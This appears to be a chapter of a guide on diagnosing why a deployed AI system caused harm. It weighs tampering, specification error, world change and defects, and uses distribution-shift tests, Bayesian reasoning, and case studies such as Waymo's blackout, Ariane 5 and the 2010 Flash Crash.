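An agent's conditions also include its tools, the websites it visits and the people who use it. For a program that books flights, an airline may move its baggage fee to a later page, a mapping service may switch from miles to kilometres, and users who once asked only for prices may start letting the program pay. Each step an agent takes affects what it meets next, so a small change early in a task can lead it into situations nobody tested. If the operator's own engineers changed a tool, that is a change to the approved version rather than to the world. If an outsider altered a page to mislead the agent, the cause is tampering, even though the statistics may look like ordinary drift.

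### Detecting a shift

A two-sample test estimates whether chance alone could explain the difference between two sets of data. For a single quantity such as loan size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes each amount and compares the share of winter enquiries at or below it with the share of spring enquiries at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Testing many quantities makes false alarms more likely, so a common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

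Text and images vary in too many ways for this to work directly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of simplifying images before testing them. The best was to run the deployed model on the old and new images and compare its output probabilities.

They also tested a popular alternative, training a classifier to tell old data from new. The bank could label its winter enquiries "old" and its spring ones "new", train the classifier on half of each, and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test enquiries, its accuracy would rarely exceed 53% by chance, so a score of 58% would mean that the enquiries differ. The office can then look at the enquiries the classifier rates most likely to be new to see what is different about the spring.

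Small shifts are easy to miss. With 200 new examples, the best method that Rabanser and colleagues tested detected 83% of large shifts but only 18% of small ones. With 10,000 examples, it detected all the large shifts and 54% of the small ones. The classifier did badly with 100 examples or fewer. A negative result from a few hundred enquiries is therefore weak evidence against a small change. The office should also compare random samples of all enquiries, as described earlier. It picked the 140 harmful conversations because they had gone wrong, so they would differ from ordinary winter ones even if the world hadn't changed.

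For language models, investigators can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and run the same tests on the embeddings. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied this approach to a model that compares images of tissue with written descriptions to find tumours. They compared reference images from three hospitals with images from two others, which used different scanners, and every test detected a shift at both.

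### Shifts that do no harm

Guan and Zhou measured how reliably the model ranked tumour images above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell by about 0.25 at one of the two hospitals and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. Yet on two common measures of distance, both sets of images were about 25 times as far from the reference as normal variation would explain. On a third measure, the images from the hospital where the score rose were twice as far from the reference as those from the other hospital.

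Rabanser and colleagues found similar cases. They trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and gave it photographs taken from the other. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this shift was harmless too.

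An investigator therefore has to check the answers as well as the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the examples that the classifier most confidently classifies as new, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. At the bank, loan officers could review the assistant's advice on the 50 most spring-like enquiries and on 50 random winter ones. If the advice is equally good for both groups, the shift is probably harmless.

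When nobody can supply the right answers, the model's confidence can serve as a partial check. At the hospital where performance fell, Guan and Zhou found that the predicted probabilities bunched around 50%. But a model can also be wrong with high confidence. If an assistant relies on last year's fees, its confidence has no cause to fall when the fees change, so a confidence check would probably miss a change in the relation between inputs and right answers.

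### When the records changed and the customers did not

The data can shift while the world stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. But the drop may also come from an ordinary defect, in which a failed database operation fills in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever. Those people will probably stay.

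Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and tried to estimate the model's accuracy without knowing who had really left. One method assumed that the listeners had changed. Its average error was 0.01 when that was true and 0.16 when the database had failed. The second figure was worse than the 0.09 from assuming that accuracy had stayed the same. Another method assumed a recording fault. Its errors were 0.05 when the database had failed and 0.41 when the listeners had changed. So an investigator who guesses the wrong source can do worse than one who makes no adjustment.

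The size of a fault was also a poor guide to its effect. In one week of a simulated deployment, a failed operation left profile data missing for a substantial share of users, but repairing the data would hardly have helped the model. A change in how the system coded payments had a larger effect.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* recommends ruling out internal causes before considering external ones. The investigator finds the subsystem where the shift first appears, checks it for a stale table, a code change or a failed job, and then looks for a known external event that could explain the data. If there is none, the procedure ends in "cannot determine". When the only evidence for a market change is that nobody found a bug, "cannot determine" is a better entry in the bank's file than "the market changed".

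### Dividing up a drop in performance

Once the office has ruled out faulty records, it may find that several conditions changed at once. Suppose the assistant receives two types of enquiry, A and B. Its overall error rate is A's share of enquiries times A's error rate, plus B's share times B's error rate.

| | Type A | Type B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% of cases, 2% error | 20% of cases, 12% error | 4% |
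| After | 50% of cases, 2% error | 50% of cases, 18% error | 10% |

The error has risen by 6 percentage points, partly because the harder type B is now more common and partly because the relation between inputs and right answers has changed for type B. To find how much each change contributed, the office can recalculate the error, changing one thing at a time.

| Order of calculation | Due to the new mix | Due to the changed relation |
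|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first (4% to 7%, then to 10%) | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Change the relation first (4% to 5.2%, then to 10%) | 4.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Average of both orders | 3.9 points | 2.1 points |

The answers differ because 1.8 of the 6 points arise only when both changes occur. The extra type B cases make up 30% of the total, and their error is now 6 points higher than it would have been before, which adds 30% of 6 points, or 1.8. All 1.8 points are attributed to whichever change comes second in the calculation.

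*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) met the same problem when replacing old causal mechanisms with new ones one at a time. It used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings, to average each mechanism's contribution over every possible order. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied the rule to drops in model performance. Two factors have two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so larger problems need approximations.

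The average is a fair way to share out a total, but it doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. The error is now 10%. Restoring the old mix alone would cut it by 4.8 points, and restoring the old relation alone by 3. A manager choosing between repairs should use those figures. The two cuts add up to more than the total, as with the joint causes in the earlier replays.

The method depends on several assumptions, and an investigator should state them beside the result.

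- **The causal structure is known.** Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that the same drop can come from a change in X or a change in Y, depending on which causes the other. Data alone generally can't settle the direction.
- **All the relevant variables are on record.** If builders need different loans because a tax rule changed and nobody recorded the rule, the method will blame something else.
- **The mechanisms change independently.** A rise in interest rates may change both who applies and what suits them, so treating these as separate causes would hide the common one.
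- **The old data cover the new cases.** Nobody can calculate how the old conditions would have treated a kind of customer who never appeared in them.
- **Nobody is attacking the system.** Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly leave out adversarial changes, so a broker's planted enquiries could appear in the results as a new mix.

The office also needs correct answers from both periods, marked by the same rules. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines brain lesions and does worse at a new hospital. The scanner or the patients may differ, or the radiologists may draw the outlines by different rules, in which case part of the drop comes from the marking.

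Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with unfamiliar cases by comparing old and new conditions only where the data overlap. They split a drop in model performance into three parts, each with a likely remedy.

| Source of the drop | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Harder cases that were already familiar are now more common | Give those cases more weight and retrain |
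| The right answers have changed for familiar cases | Collect new answers, or give the model information that explains the change |
| Cases have appeared that were rare or absent in training | Collect examples of them and retrain |

In their example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Applied to the example of types A and B, their formula attributes about 4.1 points to the mix and 1.9 to the changed relation. These figures differ slightly from the Shapley figures because the two methods weight the two periods differently, so a finding that depends on a few tenths of a point is not very reliable.

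An average can also hide the harm. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference may not matter clinically, but a small group of patients could account for most of it. The paper's procedure tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen limit in any group above a chosen size, then looks for the variables that could explain the decline. It doesn't require a full causal map. The bank would have to fix the size and the limit before looking at the results, because an unlimited search through small groups will always find one that did badly.

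### The 2023 alarm about prime numbers

A score can fall sharply even when the world hasn't changed and the model's ability has barely changed. The best-known example is GPT-4's score on prime numbers, which fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The drop led to articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many users took it as proof of a decline they had already suspected.

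In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separated capability from behaviour. A model may have an ability that it doesn't show in response to a particular prompt, and the cheap, frequent adjustments that developers make after the main training can change what it shows. They added 500 composite numbers to the original test, which contained only primes. Each version nearly always gave the same answer whatever the number, so they concluded that all were equally bad at telling primes from composites.

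The later version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. GPT-4's June version classified almost 99% of the numbers as composite. It also no longer reasoned step by step when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The two tests used different composites, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the March version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor removed numbers with small factors so that a model couldn't identify composites by their last digit. A model that answered "composite" for numbers ending in an even digit or a 5, and "prime" for all others, would score about 84%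 on the revised test. That matches the March result without any real testing for primes. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, and the researchers found its written steps mostly sound in a sample of eight answers.

Either way, the model's behaviour had changed, not the facts about prime numbers. An investigator who sees a score fall should check the test and the model's version before concluding that the world has changed.

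### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

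Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had set up these checks during its early deployment and said they had worked in smaller outages. It was changing them to match the size of the service, and giving cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

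Dividing the 1,500 stalled cars by the 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because one car may cross many signals before it stalls. Regulators asked for better data. Waymo's formal response reproduces their questions, which cover the total number of stoppages and how long they lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference in January, a Waymo representative told the state regulator only that there had been a "small number of instances" of blocked emergency vehicles. City officials questioned the company again in March.

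World change is clearly part of the explanation. Independent sources dated the power cut, and the trouble began with it. But Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and designed for them. Its confirmation process could not cope with a large fleet meeting many of them at the same time, and Waymo chose the size of the fleet.

Invented figures show why smaller outages might not have revealed the problem. Suppose the staff can answer 3,000 requests an hour, and each car in a blackout sends five an hour. A fleet of 300 cars sends 1,500 requests an hour, and nobody waits long. A fleet of 1,000 sends 5,000, and the backlog grows by 2,000 every hour. Each car behaves the same way in both cases, so a test of one car at one dark junction would pass in both.

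A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. An investigator with access to Waymo's records could replay the day in simulation with a smaller fleet, more staff or no confirmation requests. If any of these changes clears the streets, the blackout and the process were both but-for causes. On the public evidence, the incident is best described as a world change that exposed a specification error, because the process did not adequately provide for a citywide outage at the fleet's current size.

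### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The software at fault had worked on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reconstructed the sequence of events in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

1. The unit that measured the rocket's movement was almost the same as Ariane 4's, including its software.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, so one internal value grew far larger than it had on Ariane 4.
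3. The software tried to store that value in a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767, and the conversion failed.
4. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup, running identical software, had failed in the same way a moment earlier.
5. The main computer read the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over. The rocket turned too sharply, broke up and destroyed itself.

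The calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late pause in the countdown. Engineers had identified seven values that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible.

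The evidence for this account is unusually strong because investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, read their memory, and reproduced the failure in simulation. The board considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

The kind of cause is less clear. The failure resembles world change in that the software matched its approved version and met conditions outside those in which it had proved reliable. But the atmosphere and gravity had not changed. People had moved the software to a different rocket, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Nobody tested the unit with that trajectory, although the board found that a ground test would have exposed the fault.

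The inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", as quoted in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*. The computer scientist Le Lann (1996) disagreed in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, arguing that the real causes lay in an earlier failure to capture what the new rocket and its environment would require, rather than in either kind of software error.

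They disagree partly about where the software's specification ends and the system's begins. The same overflow would belong to a different category if the documents had been different.

| Trajectory declared in the unit's specification | Kind of cause | Where responsibility would mainly lie |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 4's only | World change: the unit met conditions outside its declared limits | Those who moved it to the new rocket without checking |
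| Ariane 5's | Ordinary defect: the unit failed in conditions it was meant to handle | The supplier |
| Neither, as happened | Specification error: the documents omitted a condition that mattered | The partners who agreed to the omission |

### Declaring the operating conditions

Driverless cars already have a formal statement of this kind, called an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan after Waymo expanded its domain to new areas and a new vehicle. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had already approved that expansion. An investigator can compare a car's operational design domain with the conditions on the day of an incident.

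The Ariane board wanted suppliers of every mission-critical device to declare its operating limits. It also warned against assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. For the bank, a useful declaration would name a range of interest rates, the products on sale, the types and sizes of business, and the number of conversations that staff could review. Each item needs a way to measure it and an action to take if it falls outside the declared limits. For example, if rates leave the range, the assistant stops recommending loans until someone has repeated the approval tests.

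A developer could abuse such a document by drawing the limits so narrowly that every failure falls outside them. If the bank approved its assistant only for the exact interest rate on the day of the test, any later harm would count as a world change. The investigator should ask whether the change was foreseeable over the system's expected life, and whether anyone was watching for it. Interest rates move regularly, and the bank published its own. If the assistant kept advising customers for weeks after rates left the tested range, the bank decided to keep giving advice that the market change had made wrong.

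## Weighing the explanations and stating a finding

The tests for tampering, specification error and world change often conflict. For example, the running files may match the approved version even though the harm began overnight. The risk office then has to decide how much weight to give each result. An observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

| Observation | Tampering | Specification error | World change | Ordinary defect | What it separates |
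|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running files differ from the approved version | Likely if someone altered a file | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Tampering and defects from the other two |
| Running files match the approved version | Possible | Likely | Likely | Possible | The same pairs, but weakly |
| Harm recurs on inputs from before the incident | Possible | Likely | Unlikely | Possible | World change from the rest |
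| Harm began suddenly | Likely | Unlikely, unless the objective had just changed | Possible | Likely | Specification error from the rest |
| Harmful behaviour scores well on the written objective | Possible | Likely | Possible | Possible | Specification error from the rest |
| Someone hid the purpose of a change | Likely if an insider did it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Tampering from everything else |
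| A tool's log is full of errors | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Defects from specification errors |
| Recent inputs differ from older ones | Possible | Possible | Likely | Possible | Very little, because inputs are always changing |
| The system gives a fluent reason for its answer | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Nothing |

Transcripts of the assistant politely justifying the bridging loan belong in the last row. The bank has 140 of them, but together they provide no more evidence about the cause than one would.

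### Base rates and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the current case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past incidents involved tampering. Investigators found a login from an unfamiliar device in 80 of those 100, and also in 90 of the other 900, because employees buy new phones. If a new incident includes such a login, the chance of tampering is about 47%, because 80 of the 170 past incidents with such a login involved tampering. An investigator who answers 80% has mistakenly used the share of tampering incidents that had the login.

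The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. The odds of tampering were 1 to 9 before the login was discovered, and multiplying by 8 makes them 8 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

To weigh the three explanations using Bayes' theorem, the investigator assigns each a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of all the observations under that explanation, and divides each product by the sum of the three products.

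### A worked example

A second lender has found the same kind of harm in its own assistant. Of its 20 earlier incidents, 2 were tampering, 10 were specification errors and 8 were world changes, so it uses 10%, 50% and 40% as its priors. The prior for tampering is close to the share in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, where 10 of 72 harmful agent incidents involved an attacker. The lender then makes three observations and estimates how probable each would be under each cause. It assumes that exactly one of the three causes produced the harm and that the observations are independent given the cause.

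| | Tampering | Specification error | World change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Files match the approved version | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harm recurs on earlier inputs | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Onset was sudden | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.0084 | 0.0392 | 0.0059 |
| Result | 16% | 73% | 11% |

The file check first lowers the probability of tampering to 3%. The replay on earlier inputs then nearly rules out world change and raises the probability of specification error to 93%. Finally, the sudden onset lowers the probability of specification error to 73%, because an objective that was wrong from the start should have done harm all along.

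The figure of 0.3 for the file check means that the files would still have matched 30% of the time if someone had tampered with the assistant. If the lender thinks an intruder could have faked the hashes, it should raise 0.3 to 0.9, and the result becomes about 36% for tampering, 56% for specification error and 8% for world change. Leaving the file check out gives 38%, 54% and 8%, so a clean result that an intruder could have faked is almost no evidence against tampering.

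Specification error is still the leading explanation, but a lender that puts tampering at 36% would be reckless to leave the suspect accounts open while it rewrites the instructions. Before relying on a clean result, an investigator should ask how likely the check was to come back clean even if the suspicion were true. Calculating the hashes on another machine would make a clean result stronger evidence against tampering.

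Both assumptions can also mislead. If the lender ran the file check again on the same compromised machine and counted the result as new evidence, its estimated probability of tampering would fall from 16% to 5%, even though the second check added no information.

The other assumption forces the three percentages to add up to 100 however badly all three explanations fit, and it leaves any unlisted explanation at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the lender adds ordinary defect with a prior of 20% and shrinks the other priors in proportion. It doesn't know what evidence a defect would produce, so it gives each observation a 50% chance if there was a defect. The probability of ordinary defect is then 37%, and specification error falls to 46%.

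The result also depends on the priors. A lender that started with a 30% probability of tampering would have ended at 42% instead of 16%. Because all these figures are judgements, it is more honest to report a range and to say which figure would change the decision if it were wrong.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many investigators would rather not put numbers on such judgements. Intelligence agencies have long taught an alternative, analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and the evidence, then marks in a grid whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst discards items that are consistent with every hypothesis, then tries to refute the hypotheses, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it over the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks how far the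 conclusion depends on a few items and names future events that would overturn it.

The grid is a good way to avoid investigating only the first idea that comes to mind. But its simplest form counts inconsistencies without weighing them and leaves out base rates. In the second lender's case, matching files count against tampering, sudden onset counts against specification error, and recurrence on earlier inputs counts against world change. The grid therefore produces a three-way tie, whereas the calculation gave one hypothesis a probability of 73%. Analysts can add weights, but this requires the same judgements as the calculation.

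Experiments offer little support for the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not, on a task where the right probabilities could be calculated. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring what one already believes), and the method may have made judgements less consistent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate overall than those who did not.

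In that second study, the researchers got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%. The risk office could do the same. Several people would fill in the table of likelihoods separately, before discussing it, and the office would average their results. The grid would still be useful for checking that nobody had left out a hypothesis.

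### Distinguishing attacks from failures at a floodgate

Engineers who run industrial equipment face a two-way version of this problem, telling attacks from technical failures. In *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams to Distinguish between Intentional Attacks*, Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2019) note that operators often diagnose an attack as a technical failure at first, partly because failures are far more common and partly because people assume that nobody would target their site. The mistake matters because replacing a sensor, for example, does not help if an attacker is falsifying its readings.

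Their example is a Dutch floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. If the gate closes when it should be open, it delays cargo ships, and if it opens when it should be closed, the land behind it floods. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects and each link carries probabilities. It has three layers:

- The top layer holds contributory factors, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance.
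- The middle layer holds the problem, with attack and technical failure as its possible causes.
- The bottom layer holds test results, such as whether the sensor reads correctly after cleaning.

The top layer in effect gives each site its own base rate, and the bottom layer supplies the evidence used to update it. The 2019 design also had an "others" category for cases such as an operator putting the sensor in the wrong place.

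In 2021 the group completed a working model for this floodgate problem, with attack and technical failure as the only two causes. The model needed a probability for each combination of contributory factors. Experts had suggested 14 factors, each either present or absent, which makes 16,384 combinations. Grouping similar factors reduced the 14 to eight, but that still leaves 256 combinations, and no expert can give sensible estimates for that many.

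The researchers therefore assumed that each factor acts independently. Five factors make an attack more likely, including easy network access and a lack of checks on the sensor's data. The other three, such as a location prone to fouling by marine life, point towards a technical failure. The experts give one number for each factor and a ninth, called the leak, for causes of attack that nobody has listed. A formula supplies the rest:

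P(attack) = [1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …] × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

Each v is the strength of an attack factor that is present, and each d is the strength of a failure factor that is present. With a leak of 0.05, two attack factors of 0.3 and 0.4 and one failure factor of 0.5 (invented figures), the bracket comes to about 0.60 and the answer to about 0.30. Because the model gives each factor a single strength, it can't represent two factors that are dangerous only in combination.

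Fourteen people with experience of industrial control systems helped to identify the factors and tests, and five specialists from the Dutch water sector reviewed the diagram and made no changes. Ten experts then supplied the probabilities, which the researchers averaged with equal weight. That is a small group, but the Netherlands has few such specialists.

The researchers tried the model on two invented scenarios. It rated a technical failure more likely than an attack in the first, where outsiders could not easily reach the sensor, maintenance was poor, the cable had deteriorated, and the sensor read correctly after cleaning. It rated an attack more likely in the second, where maintenance was good, an unauthorised person could easily reach the cable, and a second sensor gave wrong readings too.

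Most engineers would have given the same answers without a model, so the scenarios show only that the model gives sensible answers when all the evidence supports the same explanation. Nobody knows how often it would be right when the evidence is mixed. Specialists reported few or no attacks on Dutch water infrastructure, the operators could not share what records they had, and the researchers had neither a real floodgate nor a suitable test site. An organisation building a similar model for AI incidents would have more incidents to learn from, but the same shortage of confirmed tampering cases.

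### When there is more than one cause

Chockalingam and colleagues say their method does not directly apply when several problems arise at once. The second lender's calculation is similarly limited because it allows only one cause. Investigators of mixed cases need a clearer idea of what counts as a cause of the harm.

Under the usual legal test, a factor is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This works well for joint causes. For example, if a badly worded instruction does harm only after interest rates move, the wording and the rate change both count as causes, because removing either one would have prevented the harm.

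For a system with random outputs, the test gives a probability rather than a yes or no. In the bank's replays, clarifying the instruction cut harmful advice from 18% to 1%. If the clarification never causes harm itself, about 17 in every 18 harmful recommendations would not have happened with the clarified wording. About 8 of the 140 customers would have received bad advice anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

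The but-for test fails when a second factor would have done the same harm. Suppose an intruder marks the bridging loan as "featured" in the product library, and the scaffold recommends any featured loan immediately. If no loan has the mark, the scaffold ranks the loans by first-year cost, a bad rule that also selects the bridging loan. Removing the mark alone or correcting the rule alone would not change the recommendation, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. But the mark produced the recommendation, because the ranking step never ran.

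Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a definition of actual causation in 2005 that handles such cases. In the simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, an event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. If some other facts stay as they actually were, changing the event prevents the harm.
3. No smaller part of the event is enough to meet the second condition.

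| | Mark | Ranking rule | Ranking step | Bridging loan recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Present | Bad | Did not run | Yes |
| Remove the mark | Absent | Bad | Runs | Yes |
| Correct the rule | Present | Good | Does not run | Yes |
| Remove the mark and keep the ranking step off | Absent | Bad | Does not run | No |

The last row shows that the mark is an actual cause, because the ranking step did not run in the incident. No such row exists for the bad rule, since the loan is recommended whenever the mark is present. An engineer can run this test by disabling the ranking step and replaying the enquiry without the mark.

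If both factors had acted at once and either would have been enough to cause the harm, the harm would be overdetermined. The 2015 definition then treats the two together as the cause and each as part of it, while the 2005 definition counts each as a cause. The answer also depends on how much detail the investigator includes when describing the system. If the diagram left out the ranking step, the featured mark would look like a case of overdetermination.

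The bad rule caused none of these recommendations, but the bank needs to fix it too, because if the bank only removes the mark, the rule will produce the same advice the next morning.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The programs involved were simple compared with a language model, but the crash is one of the most closely studied failures of automated systems. Investigators have proposed causes that include tampering, specification error and world change.

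The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that October. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the value of waiting buy orders for the E-Mini, a widely traded contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen 55% since early morning.

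At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it took price and time into account.

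The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard halted trading in it for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

On this account, the program's fault was a specification error. It followed its settings exactly, and those settings used volume as a sign that there were enough buyers. The thin market was a change in conditions that exposed the error. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

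In 2015 the US authorities added a case of tampering when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept several very large sell orders a few steps away from the current price and moved them whenever the price came near. On the day of the crash it modified its orders more than 81,000 times, and these orders made up 20 to 29% of all visible sell orders. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted the CFTC's findings.

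In its summary of the complaint, the CFTC (2015) carefully alleged that Sarao's conduct contributed to an imbalance of orders, which contributed to market conditions, which led to the crash. Terence Hendershott, the regulator's expert, made a similar claim in a declaration quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. If each of the three links independently had a 70% chance of being right, the whole chain would have a 34% chance. Sarao's admission doesn't strengthen the case for the whole chain much, because he knew what he had done but had no special knowledge of why the market fell. When he was sentenced to home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still said only that his trades "may have contributed".

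Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the link between Sarao's orders and the price. They used order records accurate to the millisecond to measure how prices moved in the five seconds after sell orders built up at the distances from the market price that Sarao used. Across 34 trading days, 2,400 extra contracts, the quantity he typically placed, were associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. The crash was about 500 basis points, or about 37,000 times larger. The imbalance between buy and sell orders had also been high on several other days that spring without a crash. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause, and that he could not have foreseen the crash even if he was one.

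That is strong evidence against a direct effect on prices. It is weaker evidence against the regulator's claim that the orders helped drive buyers away, because an average over 34 mostly ordinary days may not describe a market close to a crash. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out trading programs that watched for such imbalances and withdrew. Researchers do not have those programs, so they cannot replay the day. The timing is also ambiguous, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. The orders were not there during that fall but could have driven buyers away earlier.

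Aldrich and colleagues found that the sell program, combined with the state of the market, was enough to explain the crash. Others have doubted the program's role. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) cites an analysis by Nanex, a market data company, which found that most of the fund's selling came after prices had reached their lowest point. This is consistent with the official figures, which show that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m.

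But those 35,000 may have been enough. Up to then, long-term sellers had sold a net of over 80,000 contracts, while long-term buyers had bought a net of about 50,000. Without the program, the buyers would have bought slightly more than the sellers sold. This is a rough estimate, since some buyers bought only because the price had dropped.

Two other studies look at how the fall spread. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, so they probably made the fall worse by trading as usual. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a second paper called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the buying and selling that keeps prices equal across exchanges. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares that first showed this breakdown were also the first to crash.

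| Factor | Kind | Best-supported role |
|---|---|---|
| A sell program that ignored price and time | Specification error | Probably a but-for cause |
| Few buyers after a day of bad news | World change | Probably a but-for cause |
| Sarao's false orders | Tampering | At most a contributing factor, of unknown size |
| Traders passing contracts back and forth, and the breakdown in arbitrage | Systems working as usual in unusual conditions | The way the fall grew and spread |

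Sarao was guilty of tampering whether or not it caused the crash. Similarly, an investigator who finds an intruder in the bank's document library should not assume that the intruder caused the incident, because it is easy to blame a proven crime for everything else that went wrong at the time.

### Wording the finding

A finding should state the cause, the contributing factors, the confidence in each claim, what nobody examined, and a prediction that can test the repair. It should say that something "caused" the harm only if the harm would probably not have happened without it. For anything weaker, "contributed to" is better, with an estimate of how much.

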